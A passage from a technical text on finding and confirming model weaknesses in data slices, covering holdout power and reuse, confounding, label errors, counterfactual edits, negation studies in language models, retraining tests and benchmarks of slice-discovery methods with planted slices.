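| Simulated audit | Items (discovery, holdout) | True gap 5 points | 10 points | 15 points | Gap needed for 80% power |
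|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 80, 80 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 75, 75 | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 55, 60 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

So JANUS's failure to confirm anything on MuSiQue and LongBench v2 is very weak evidence about whether Claude Haiku 4.5 has weaknesses of ordinary size. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that some property of the LongBench questions has a true gap of 15 points. JANUS would fail to confirm a real gap of that size 96% of the time, so after a negative result the probability should still be about 49%. If the developer had instead given a 50% chance to a gap of 47 points, which JANUS confirms 82% of the time, the probability should fall to about 15%.

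A developer who finds no significant difference should therefore report how large a weakness the test could have missed. If a slice has three errors in 20 items, the measured error rate is 15%, but the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is 34%. Reporting only "no significant difference" would hide the possibility that the model fails on a third of such inputs.

### Using the holdout set twice

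Suppose the test on the holdout set doesn't confirm the "though" slice, but the developer notices that the model did badly on the long tweets with "though". If they test that narrower slice on the same holdout set, they are again measuring a slice on the errors that suggested it.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, show how large the resulting error can be. They generated random data with 10,000 columns and assigned each record one of two labels at random, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time. They split the records into training and holdout sets of 10,000 each. Then they picked columns that seemed related to the label in the training set and kept those that showed the same relationship in the holdout set. A classifier built from 500 of these columns was over 63% accurate on the holdout set. This accuracy was misleading after only one round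 of checking because the researchers had used the holdout set to choose the columns.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program through which the analyst queries the holdout set. For each quantity the analyst asks about, it compares the training value with the holdout value. If they differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points with a little random noise added, it returns the training value. Otherwise it returns the holdout value with noise. This reveals so little about individual holdout items that the analyst can't easily tailor later questions to them. The number of over-threshold differences the program can handle grows with the square of the size of the holdout set. *The Generic Holdout* treats this as a serious limit and proposes a framework that allows many more questions.

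Thresholdout is not much help with rare slices because it works with averages over the whole holdout set. Misclassified tweets containing "though" make up only 0.45% of all tweets, and without the weakness they would make up 0.25%. That difference of 0.2 points is far below a threshold of 4 points, so Thresholdout would return the discovery figure every time. A much lower threshold would require a much larger holdout set.

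A simpler option is to divide the holdout set into several parts and use each only once, though each part is smaller. Alternatively, a colleague can keep the holdout set and answer only "pass" or "fail". If the developer tests one slice in each of three rounds, the choice of the second slice can depend on two possible answers, and the choice of the third on four possible pairs of answers. That makes at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 possible tests, so a threshold of 0.05/7 keeps the chance of a false pass below 5%. This bound holds only if the colleague doesn't reveal the error rates or show any of the items.

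### Repeated splits and shared faults

Repantis and colleagues split their saved results at random 200 times and counted how often each slice passed. The long chain of lookups passed in all 200 splits, and a combination of three difficulties passed in 132. For MuSiQue, no property passed in 197 of the splits, and for LongBench v2, none passed in 194. The researchers use these counts to check whether their results depended on one lucky split, and warn that the counts are not independent confirmation.

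This is because every split uses the same errors. Suppose a harmless word occurs in 40 tweets and the model happens to get 14 of them wrong, when we would expect about six. If we divide the tweets at random into two groups of 20, both groups will have a lift of more than 10 points in 90% of the splits. The word would seem to pass repeatedly, but every pass would come from the same chance excess of errors.

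A single split can have a similar problem if related items end up on both sides. A random split of the translation test would probably put sentences about the castle clubs in both sets, and the mistranslated club name would then seem to confirm that the system has trouble with castles. Splitting by document prevents this.

Splitting by document doesn't remove faults that affect the whole test set. If the annotators labelled titles such as "Pope" inconsistently, both halves will contain the inconsistency. The same applies to a biased grader or to tweets that all come from one month. A holdout test shows only that the slice has more recorded errors on items collected and graded in the same way. To find out whether the weakness exists elsewhere, the developer needs items from another source and someone to check the reference answers.

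### Collecting items for a rare slice

New items cost less than the table of sample sizes suggests, because a developer can search for the feature before paying anyone to label tweets. A program might have to search 3,600 tweets to find 61 with "though", but people need to label only those 61. This works for any feature that a program can read from the input. A slice such as "positive tweet containing 'not'" also depends on the label, so people have to label all the new tweets with "not" and then keep the positive ones.

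The new tweets may be harder or easier than the old ones, so the developer should also collect tweets without "though" from the same source. If the developer has to measure accuracy on those too, confirming the drop from 86% to 74% takes about 136 tweets with the word and 136 without it.

If natural examples are too scarce, people or a language model can write some. But someone who knows the suspected weakness may write unusually hard examples, and a language model may write 60 variations on the same few sentences. The comparison examples should therefore come from the same writer, with the same instructions except for the feature. Written examples may also differ from what users send, so the tested model may perform differently on real inputs.

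Whatever the source, the developer should fix the number of items in advance, because stopping as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05 makes a false confirmation more likely. People should label the items without seeing the model's answers. The developer should also remove any new items that are near-copies of items in the discovery set.

When new items are easy to get, the developer does not need to split the old test set. They can search all of it and collect fresh items only for the shortlisted slices.

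### Testing known slices on each new version

A confirmed slice is worth testing again whenever the model or its prompt changes. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) studied such changes in an agent that fixes software bugs, using 500 reported problems divided into slices.

| Change | Problems solved before | Problems solved after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
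| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| First prompt change | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second prompt change | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Some slices got worse even when the overall score rose by almost 25 points. Muse and colleagues count any increase in failures as a regression, and their slices average only about ten problems, so one additional failure can make a slice count as worse. Chance could easily explain the first row. Suppose Opus failed 15 problems that Sonnet had solved, but solved 42 that Sonnet had failed, which gives the same overall gain. If these changes were scattered at random over 50 slices of ten problems, we would expect six or seven slices to get worse.

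CASPER also uses the old version's results to form the slices, favouring those in which the agent solved nearly all or nearly none of the problems. A slice in which the old version solved every problem can only stay the same or get worse. The table is therefore a good reason to examine slices as well as the overall score, but weak evidence that any particular slice regressed.

Running every item on every version can be expensive. CASPER runs a few problems from each slice on the new version and uses the results, along with the agent's logs, to predict which slices have regressed. Its rankings were better than random order, so a team with a limited budget could use them to decide which slices to test in full.

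For the full test, the developer can run both versions on the same items and look only at those where the result changed. Suppose a slice has 60 items, and the new version breaks 12 that used to work and fixes three. If the versions were equally good on this slice, each change would be equally likely to be a breakage or a fix. The chance of 12 or more breakages among 15 changes would then be 1.8%, which is fair evidence for one slice chosen in advance. With 30 slices on the list, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.17%, so the developer would need more items before blocking a release on statistical grounds alone.

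If the team adds items from a list of known slices to the training data, or adjusts the prompt until those items pass, a good score on them no longer shows that the model handles similar inputs. The team can keep the old items to catch a known bug if it returns, but it needs new ones to check that a repair works in general.

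## Checking whether the feature causes the errors

Even when tests on fresh data confirm that a model does worse on a slice, the errors may be caused by something else that the slice's items share. For example, a holdout test might confirm that a classifier does worse on tweets containing "though" only because those tweets are longer than average and the classifier has trouble with long tweets. A developer who blamed the word would then collect more tweets containing "though", when the training data needed more long tweets. Repantis and colleagues therefore treat a confirmed property as associated with the errors, without claiming that it causes them.

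They can say a little more about their linked tables, because they wrote the questions and deliberately added or removed the long chain of lookups. In several of the errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 returned a code from partway along the chain, such as the vendor's number when the question asked for the renewal code at the end. We would expect this kind of mistake if the length of the chain caused the difficulty. Developers rarely have this much control over a test set, so they need other ways to separate a feature's effect from the effects of whatever accompanies it.

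### Comparing tweets of the same length

Suppose that the classifier is better at short tweets than at long ones, and that "though" occurs mostly in long ones. The figures for length are invented:

| | Share of all tweets | Share of "though" tweets | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Short | 60% | 20% | 90% |

The overall accuracy is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 90% = 86%. If the word itself made no difference, the accuracy on "though" tweets would be 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 90% = 82%. The measured accuracy is 74%, which is 12 points below the overall accuracy, and length alone explains 4 of those points. Length is a *confounder*, a property associated with both the feature and the errors.

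The simplest remedy is to compare tweets within *strata*, groups that are alike on the confounder. If the classifier got 72% of the long "though" tweets and 82% of the short ones right, it would be 8 points below its usual accuracy for each length, and length could not explain that gap. If it got 80% and 90% right, its usual accuracy for each length, then length would explain all of the slice's lower accuracy.

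A test can combine the strata by adding up the errors expected in each. Of the 343 "though" tweets, 274 would be long and 69 short, so we would expect 54.8 + 6.9 = 61.7 errors. The classifier made 89. The chance of at least that many is about 0.00015, compared with 0.000000004 when we ignored length. That is still good evidence if someone suspected the word in advance, but in a search of 5,000 words it would not meet the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00001.

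Confounding can also hide a weakness. If 80% of the tweets with some word were short, we would expect 88% accuracy on them. If we measured 86%, the result would look normal, even though the classifier did 2 points worse than on other tweets of the same length.

Strata become too small when there are several confounders. Five yes/no properties make 32 strata, with about 11 "though" tweets in each on average. A *logistic regression* avoids this by estimating the contribution of every property at once:

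log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × though + *c* × long.

Here *p* is the probability of an error, and "though" and "long" are 1 for tweets that have the property and 0 for the others. Among tweets of the same length, "though" multiplies the odds of an error by e^*b*. With the 8-point drops above, this factor is 1.6 for long tweets and 2.0 for short ones, and the regression would give a single value in between.

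Both methods adjust only for recorded properties, and they can also adjust too much. "Though" usually comes with a second clause, which makes the tweet longer. If the second clause confuses the classifier, some of the apparent effect of length is really an effect of the construction, and adjusting for length makes "though" look less harmful than it is. Whether to adjust for length therefore depends on what the developer thinks makes these tweets long, because the cause can't be determined from the item scores.

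The type of error can also help show whether a feature causes it. *What's Hard in English RST Parsing?* (2023) studies parsers that label how the parts of a text relate, for example as contrast or cause. It examines 174 places where a "distractor", such as the word "but", would normally signal a different relation from the correct one. Most parsers of one type got 108 of these wrong, and in 74 of the 108 the wrong label fitted the distractor. This is consistent with the distractors misleading the parsers, but the evidence would be stronger with a figure for how often the parsers choose those labels when no distractor is present.

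### When the reference answer is wrong

Sometimes the cause is in the test set. The name finder's low score on "Pope" had a p-value of 0.003, even though Graliński and colleagues traced it to inconsistent labels. Suppose the training data label "Pope John Paul" as a person's name and the test data label only "John Paul". A model that learned its training data perfectly would then get the test sentence wrong, and more training data with the same labels would not help.

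Hedderich and colleagues found a similar fault in how text was prepared, rather than how it was labelled. One of the error patterns they found for a name-finding model was a pair of bracket symbols, which pointed to a difference in how two collections of text had been processed.

Label errors could also explain part of the "though" slice. The labels in that dataset come from emoticons: a program marked a tweet as positive if it contained a happy face and negative if it contained a sad one, then deleted the face. A tweet that complains about the food and praises the service could have ended with either. If the classifier is truly right on a share *a* of the tweets and a share *e* of the labels are wrong, the measured accuracy is

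*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*,

provided the two kinds of mistake are unrelated. A classifier that was right on 90% of all tweets would score 87% where 4% of the labels were wrong, and 74% where 20% were. So wrong labels could produce the whole gap, but only if they were five times as common among the "though" tweets.

This problem becomes more common as models improve, because a larger share of the remaining "errors" are disputes about the label. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) compared current models with human labels for the sentiment of movie reviews. Agreement ranged from 92.25% for GPT-5.4 mini to 95.25% for GLM-5.1, and most of the disagreements were over statements with both good and bad points. For example, the human annotator marked "light, cute and forgettable" as positive, while both models called it negative. A slice search on these results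 might well report words that join opposing opinions, even though the models could be right about many of the items.

To check for wrong labels, people can relabel a sample of items from inside and outside the slice without seeing the old labels or the model's answers. The sample has to include items that the model apparently got right. If people recheck only the apparent errors, corrections can only raise the model's measured accuracy, and will raise it most in the slice with the most errors.

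### Changing only the suspected cause

A developer can get more direct evidence by changing only the suspected word or construction in a test example, running the model on both versions, and comparing the answers. This requires that the developer can still run the model.

In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) built a tool that edits all the items in a slice by rule. They tried it on BiDAF, an older system that answers questions by picking a phrase from a passage. Four of the ten experts in their study suspected that BiDAF made errors because of "distractors", meaning other names or numbers of the same type as the right answer. For example, when asked who composed a theme tune in 2005, it named someone who had arranged it in 1996.

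BiDAF made 192 errors by choosing a distractor. Wu and colleagues replaced each wrongly chosen phrase with a "#" and ran BiDAF again. It got 91 of the questions right, gave the same phrase in 45 cases, now with the "#" in it, and made a different mistake in 56, nearly always by choosing another distractor. They conclude that distractors confuse BiDAF when it is wrong. But the slice comparison shows almost no weakness, since BiDAF was right on 80% of questions whose answer was a name, date or similar item, and on 79% of those whose passage also contained a distractor.

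The edit's result looks more impressive than the slice's partly because Wu and colleagues edited only errors. A wrong answer can't get worse, and deleting the phrase that a system chose forces it to choose something else, which will sometimes be right. A fair test also edits the items that the model got right. *TACRED Revisited* (2020), which used the same method to study systems that extract relations from text, measured the error rate on all items with a distractor, right and wrong, before rewriting any. That step keeps a developer from spending time on a feature that the model handles well on average.

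The next table shows why both directions matter. Suppose we replace "though" with "but" in all 343 tweets and get these invented results:

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 226 | 28 |
| Wrong before | 30 | 59 |

Replacing "though" with "but" removes a third of the errors and creates 28 new ones, so accuracy hardly changes. The removed errors therefore don't prove that "though" caused them. The classifier is unstable on these tweets regardless of which of the two words they contain.

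Even harmless edits change many answers. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, present CheckList, a method for testing language systems on one ability at a time. It uses three types of test:

- A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple examples with known answers.
- An *invariance test* makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as swapping one city for another.
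- A *directional test* makes a change that should move the answer a particular way. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet, for example, should not make its sentiment more positive.

Adding random links and user names to tweets about airlines noticeably changed the predictions of five sentiment classifiers on 7% to 25% of the tweets. A developer who removes "though" and sees 15% of the answers change therefore needs to know how many would change after an irrelevant edit of the same size. Invariance and directional tests don't need reference answers, so wrong labels can't affect them.

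The commercial systems of 2019 had severe problems with negation and contrast, even in simple examples. BERT and RoBERTa, in the last two columns, are research models trained on movie reviews.

| Kind of sentence | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain opinion, such as "I despised that aircraft" | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| "The food is not poor" | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
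| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |

The figures are failure rates. The first row shows that the systems could usually judge a plain opinion, so the failures in the rows below come from what the other sentences add.

A slice search would probably have missed this weakness in BERT. About 18% of the movie reviews in its validation set contain a negation, and BERT was right on 91.5% of those, against 92.7% overall. The lift relative to the remaining reviews is only about 1.5 points. Real reviews usually contain several clues to the writer's opinion, so a model can misread "not" and still get the label right. The edited sentences remove the other clues, and BERT's errors on them establish that it can't handle certain negations. The small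 lift shows that this rarely mattered on the validation set.

CheckList also helps people think of causes to test. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 18 people to spend two hours looking for bugs in a model. On average, those working without guidance found 2.2 significant bugs, those with a list of abilities to test found 5.5, and those who also had tools for generating examples found 6.2.

### Negation and contrast in current models

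Negation still causes errors in much newer models. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, made 105,048 pairs of questions that differ only by a negation, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" The eight models they tested gave the same answer to both questions, and so got the negated one wrong, in 37% to 71% of the cases where they had answered the original correctly. The rate was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

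Because each pair shares everything but the negation, question length and topic can't explain these errors. The errors were also more common when the model was more confident of its original answer, so a lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation. The result shows that negation can cause errors in these models. But people seldom ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", so the result doesn't measure how many errors negation causes in the requests that a developer's users send.

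Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, used 648 pairs of unfinished sentences, one plain and one negated, and checked which of two words the model preferred as the ending. Six small open models chose correctly for 92% to 97% of the plain sentences but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, where guessing would give 50%. One model completed "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Yet the negation shifted the model's preference towards the right word in at least 95% of pairs, so most of the wrong choices came from a shift that was too small.

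Zhou and colleagues then tested for a cause inside the model by blocking its later layers from drawing on most of the earlier words. Llama 3.1's accuracy on negated sentences rose from 50.5% to 67.8%, which suggests that those layers respond to familiar word associations, such as that between "fly" and "bird", and override the negation. Slices and edited sentences cannot provide this kind of test.

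*WUGNECTIVES* (2025) gives models sentences with made-up words, so that they can't rely on what they know about the things described. For example, a reader can tell from "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" that wugs are leafy vegetables. Models were notably weak on words that signal a concession, and often scored below chance when "although" or "even though" opened the sentence. They did better on words that signal a cause, with 13 of 17 models scoring at least 5 points above chance.

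So the difficulty that Graliński and colleagues suspected behind "though" remains, although current models judge the sentiment of most reviews correctly. The newer tests use unusual questions and made-up words, so a developer with a "though" slice should still run the edits on their own model and data.

### Edits that change too much

An edit is a fair test only if it changes nothing but the feature, which is hard to do in language. Yoon and colleagues first made 126,756 pairs and had GPT-5.6 Luna check each one. It rejected 17%, nearly all because the edit had changed more than it should. Most of the rejected questions used "never", as in "What is never the capital of India?", which adds the idea of time. People also found this fault hard to judge. When three of the researchers checked 240 pairs for it, all three agreed on only 77%.

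The wording of an edit can affect accuracy even if the meaning stays the same. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found very different accuracy depending on whether it expressed the same negation with a prefix (as in "unlikely") or with the word "not". A developer who tried only one form could easily blame negation in general for a problem specific to that form, or miss a problem that the other form would reveal.

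For "though", different edits test different causes. Here are three for the made-up tweet "the food was cold, though I'd go back":

| Edited tweet | Cause it tests | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| "the food was cold, but I'd go back" | the word "though" | very little |
| "the food was cold. I'd go back" | an explicit sign of contrast | punctuation |
| "I'd go back" | a second, opposing opinion | length and overall sentiment |

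If errors disappear only after the third edit, the cause could be the mixture of opinions or the length of the tweet. To find out which, the developer could replace the complaint with a neutral clause of the same length, such as "we had the soup". The third edit can also change the right answer, so a person has to label the new version. Some experts who tried Errudite worried about such unintended effects. It helps to read a sample of the edited items before counting results, and to try at least two wordings of each edit.

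### Retraining as a test

If a feature causes errors because the model has seen too few examples of it, training on more examples should reduce the errors. Graliński and colleagues tried this with "though". They trained the tweet classifier on 774,998 tweets, half of the training set, then trained it again with 18,009 additional "though" tweets and once more with 18,009 random ones.

| Training data | Overall accuracy |
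|---|---|
| Half the training set | 85.558% |
| Same, plus "though" tweets | 85.704% |
| Same, plus random tweets | 85.383% |

Adding the "though" tweets raised the accuracy by 0.146 points, and adding the random tweets lowered it by 0.175. There is no good reason for 18,009 more ordinary tweets to make a classifier worse, so the drop is most likely noise. Training involves random choices, and two runs on the same data rarely give identical models. If noise can lower the score by 0.175 points, it can also raise it by 0.146, so three single runs can't show that the "though" tweets helped.

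Overall accuracy was also the wrong thing to measure, because completely fixing the weakness would raise it by only about 0.24 points. Accuracy on the "though" tweets would rise by 12 points, which is much easier to distinguish from noise. With a standard deviation between runs of 0.15 points, a developer measuring overall accuracy would need about 13 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.15 points.

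Hedderich and colleagues repeated their retraining experiment 20 times on the name finder that did badly outside news articles. They took the 50 strongest error patterns PREMISE had found, drew five training sentences for each from the more varied collection, and trained the model a little further. The F1 score rose from 0.61 to an average of 0.67 (standard error 0.003). With random sentences from the same collection, it rose only to 0.62 (standard error 0.005). The difference of 0.05 is more than eight times its own standard error, so chance in the choice of sentences or in the training can't explain it. The standard errors also imply that in a single pair of runs, the random sentences would have given the higher score about 3% of the time.

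This is good evidence that the patterns identify useful training data, but weaker evidence about why the model failed, because several patterns reflected labelling rules or the unlabelled Bible passages. Training on such passages teaches the model to leave "Samuel" unlabelled, which raises the score without making the model better at finding names. The random sentences may also have contained fewer names than the chosen ones. A stricter comparison would use two sets with the same number of names. Similarly, a stricter test of "though" would add other tweets of the same length instead of random ones.

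Retraining can also introduce a new fault that a higher score hides. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to change its answer when a question was negated. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples of acceptable answers raised the share of answers it changed from 58% to 97% on questions like those in training. But the model had learned to give the same few replies to nearly everything. A measure of answer variety, which would be zero if the model always gave the same answer, fell from 91% to 8%. On other kinds of question, when its usual reply happened to be the original answer, it changed that answer in only 19% of cases, down from 34% before training. A different training method, which strengthened the model's own reaction to the negation, raised that figure to 40% and kept most of the variety.

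## Testing the search methods themselves

Checking the slices a search reports can expose false ones, but it can't show which weaknesses the search missed. Counting the missed weaknesses would require a complete list of the model's weaknesses. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, point out that making such a list would mean checking the model on every meaningful subset of the data, which is not realistic. Without the list, false slices are hard to count too, because a reported slice that matches no known weakness may be a mistake or a new discovery. Chen and colleagues found no standard way to evaluate these methods, and say that researchers often build their own datasets and make only limited comparisons.

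The usual solution is to build a weakness, called a *planted slice*, into the model or the data and see whether the search finds it.

### Ways to plant a slice

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, planted slices in photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They altered the data in three ways:

- For a *rare* slice, they kept so few examples of a subgroup that it made up only 1% to 10% of its class.
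- For a *correlation* slice, they made the class go together with some other property, such as birds with sky, so that a model could learn to rely on the sky.
- For a *noisy label* slice, they flipped up to 30% of the labels in a subgroup.

They then trained a model on the altered data and used it only if its accuracy was at least 10 points lower inside the slice than outside. A trained model may also have weaknesses that nobody planted, so a search that finds one of those would seem to fail. The researchers therefore also simulated models by drawing predictions at random, with extra errors inside the slice and no pattern to the errors outside it.

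Plumb and colleagues used SpotCheck, a program that draws pictures of simple shapes. They trained models to detect squares but gave the wrong label to every training picture of a chosen kind, such as those with both a square and a circle. The test pictures kept their correct labels. The models were right on about 99% of the test pictures outside these planted slices and almost none inside them, so any other weaknesses affected few pictures.

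A third approach is to insert a misleading signal. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, added a tag, a stripe or a blur to all the training X-rays from one age group and left the test X-rays unchanged. A model that learns to rely on the signal will fail on that age group's test X-rays. For each of the three signals, the worst slice that their search method found came from the altered age group.

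Testers can insert word patterns into text in a similar way. Suppose a model gets 140 of 1,000 questions wrong, with no pattern to the errors. If a program adds the same two rare words to 30% of the questions the model got wrong and 5% of those it got right, the pair appears in 85 questions, of which the model got 42 (49%) wrong. A search for word combinations, such as PREMISE, should then report the pair.

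### Clustering embeddings

Planted slices are most common in tests of methods that don't start from a list of features. These methods use *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent items so that similar items get similar numbers. They group items with similar embeddings and look for groups with many errors. Domino, the method that Eyuboglu and colleagues developed, has three steps:

1. It computes an embedding of each item with a model such as CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space, so that a photograph of a beach lies close to the word "beach".
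2. It sorts the items into clusters that are alike in their embeddings, true labels and predicted labels.
3. It averages the embeddings in a cluster, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference.

The second step uses a *mixture model*, which assumes that each cluster has its own typical embedding and its own mix of labels. An item fits a cluster *S* in proportion to

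P(*S*) × P(*z* | *S*) × P(*y* | *S*)^*γ* × P(*ŷ* | *S*)^*γ*,

where *z* is the item's embedding, *y* its true label and *ŷ* the predicted one. With a larger *γ*, the clusters contain more uniform errors, such as empty skies that the model labelled as birds, but their images may have less in common.

Domino identified 36% of the slices across 1,235 test settings, 12 percentage points more than the best earlier method. In the settings with photographs, the phrase it ranked first out of thousands was the planted slice's name or a synonym 35% to 41% of the time, depending on the type of slice.

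The main score was *precision at 10*, the share of a cluster's ten best-fitting items that belong to the planted slice. On rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, Domino averaged 64%, about twice the next-best method's score. On correlation slices, it scored lower than a baseline that grouped items by their true and predicted labels. This makes sense because if a model mistakes sky for birds, most of its false alarms will be pictures of sky, which can be found without clustering.

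Precision at 10 uses only the cluster that best matches each planted slice. A method that returned one good cluster and 49 meaningless ones would get a perfect score, though a developer would have to look through all 50. Measuring how much of a slice a method finds is also difficult. Zhang and colleagues note that the clusters may split a true slice or merge several, so the result depends on the rule for matching clusters to slices.

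### SpotCheck's discovery rates

Plumb and colleagues say a reported group *belongs* to a planted slice if at least 80% of the group's images come from that slice. They count the slice as *found* if the groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of the slice's images. The *discovery rate* is the share of planted slices found, and the *false discovery rate* is the share of reported groups that belong to no planted slice.

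Suppose a model fails on all 100 zebra pictures in a test set, and a search reports three groups that don't overlap:

| Reported group | Images | Zebras among them | Belongs to the slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| zebras with people | 50 | 45 | yes |
| zebras without people | 40 | 38 | yes |
| striped things | 30 | 15 | no |

The first two groups contain 83 of the 100 zebras, so the search has found the slice and the discovery rate is 100%. One of the three groups belongs to no slice, so the false discovery rate is 33%.

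The researchers tested four methods on 100 models, each with one to three planted slices. They also planted slices in models trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and lowered both 80% thresholds to 50% for those models. PlaneSpot, their own method, reduces the model's internal representation of each image to two dimensions, then clusters the images by position and by the model's confidence.

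| Method | Discovery rate, drawn shapes | False discovery rate, drawn shapes | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

All four methods did much worse on photographs, even with the easier thresholds. They also did worse when a model had several weaknesses, often because they merged two planted slices into one group. Earlier benchmarks mostly used models with one planted slice, so their results were probably too optimistic. The drawn-shape results may also be optimistic, because the researchers tuned each method's settings on 20 other models with known weaknesses, which a developer with a real model can't do.

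The false discovery rates also make the methods look slightly better than they are. They are calculated using only the top groups in each list, up to the number the method needed to reach its discovery rate, and they exclude models on which the method found nothing.

This false discovery rate also differs from the one that Benjamini–Hochberg controls, which concerns slices that look weak only by chance. SpotCheck counts a group as false if it doesn't match a planted slice. A group with half its images from each of two planted slices would count as false, although the model would fail on new images of the same kinds. SpotCheck's models also make almost no errors outside the planted slices, which leaves few errors that could form a chance slice. A developer therefore can't infer from PlaneSpot's 2% rate how many chance slices it would report for a model whose errors are scattered over the whole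 test set.

### Rankings that change with the benchmark

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, tested PlaneSpot on Domino's benchmark. Their own method, MCSD, links each item to the items most similar to it and looks for a group with a high loss and many links inside the group. These are the precision-at-10 scores:

| Method | Rare | Correlation | Noisy labels |
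|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 61.1% | 47.4% | 60.6% |
| Domino | 52.5% | 36.2% | 51.7% |
| Spotlight | 28.7% | 32.3% | 43.2% |
| PlaneSpot | 18.1% | 26.1% | 29.4% |

PlaneSpot came first on SpotCheck and last here. One likely reason is that the two benchmarks plant their slices differently. A SpotCheck model that gives the wrong answer on every picture with a square and a circle has to learn to recognise that combination, so its internal representation probably separates those pictures from the rest. Training does little to make a model separate a subgroup it has rarely seen. PlaneSpot relies on the model's own representation, so it has an advantage only in the first case. Eyuboglu and colleagues found a similar pattern. On photographs, clustering the trained model's own representation scored nearly 15 points below clustering CLIP embeddings, but the gap was much smaller for correlation slices,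 where the model has learned to recognise the misleading property.

*CB-SLICE* (2026) works with models that first predict concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predict the class from those concepts. It finds the concepts that most affect the wrong predictions, then uses them to cluster the errors and describe each cluster. The paper compares it with four other slice-finding methods and a simple clustering baseline on four datasets, each with two known weak groups. The table gives precision at 10 for models whose concept and class stages were trained one after the other.

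| Dataset | Known weak groups | CB-SLICE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | land birds on water, water birds on land | 78% | 72% (Domino) |
| CelebA | blond men, women with heavy makeup | 92% | 63% (Domino) |
| MetaShift | cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 82% | 83% (GEORGE) |
| MNIST-Sum | two 1s not in red, two 2s | 95% | 50% (HiBug2) |

These results are good, but the concept lists included the properties that define most of the weak groups, such as the background in Waterbirds and the colour red in MNIST-Sum. A developer who doesn't suspect the background may not have labels for it, and CB-SLICE would then probably do worse.

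Another recent paper, *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), adds a person to the search. A program picks an item, an annotator says whether it belongs to the slice, and the program uses the answer to choose the next item. This works best when the program picks the items it classifies with the least certainty. The researchers tested the method on online comments from a toxicity dataset, using embeddings from Llama 3.1. For a slice based on readers' "disagree" reactions, the program classified 85.8% of the test comments correctly after 250 of the 12,504 available labels. Slices about identity, such as comments mentioning women or Christians, were easier to learn, probably because the comments in them share more words.

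The saving in labels is large, but the test doesn't show that the program can discover an unknown weakness, because the researchers chose the slices in advance. The 85.8% is also hard to interpret without knowing the size of the slice. If 80% of the comments were outside it, a program that always answered "no" would be right 80% of the time.

### Clusters made of failures

A cluster can contain almost nothing but errors even if the model does well on that kind of item. Plumb and colleagues describe a model that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. If there are 200 such pictures, the model gets 20 wrong. A method that returns only those 20 makes the model seem always wrong about zebras with people.

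Clustering methods tend to do this because they use the errors to form the clusters. The method of Wang and colleagues groups test items that the same training examples influence. In a simplified version that uses only the model's last layer, the similarity of two items is

[(*y* − *p*) · (*y*′ − *p*′)] × (*x* · *x*′),

where *x* is the model's representation of an item, *p* is its list of predicted class probabilities, and *y* is the true answer, written as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. When the model is right and confident, *y* − *p* is close to zero, so the item's similarity to any other item is also close to zero. Two news stories about the same event can therefore end up in different clusters because the model got one right and the other wrong.

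Wang and colleagues applied the method to a classifier that had made 475 errors on 7,600 news stories. Nine clusters, with 452 stories in total, had a combined accuracy of 3%, so they contained about 438 of the 475 errors. One cluster consisted of 45 business stories that the classifier had labelled "world", perhaps because they mentioned countries. The clusters are useful for sorting the errors, but the 0% accuracy in this one doesn't show how often the classifier is wrong about business stories that mention countries.

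CB-SLICE has the same problem because it clusters only errors, so every cluster has an error rate of 100%. Its models classified about 80% of the land birds on water correctly, so even this well-known weak group has an error rate of about 20%.

### What people conclude from the clusters

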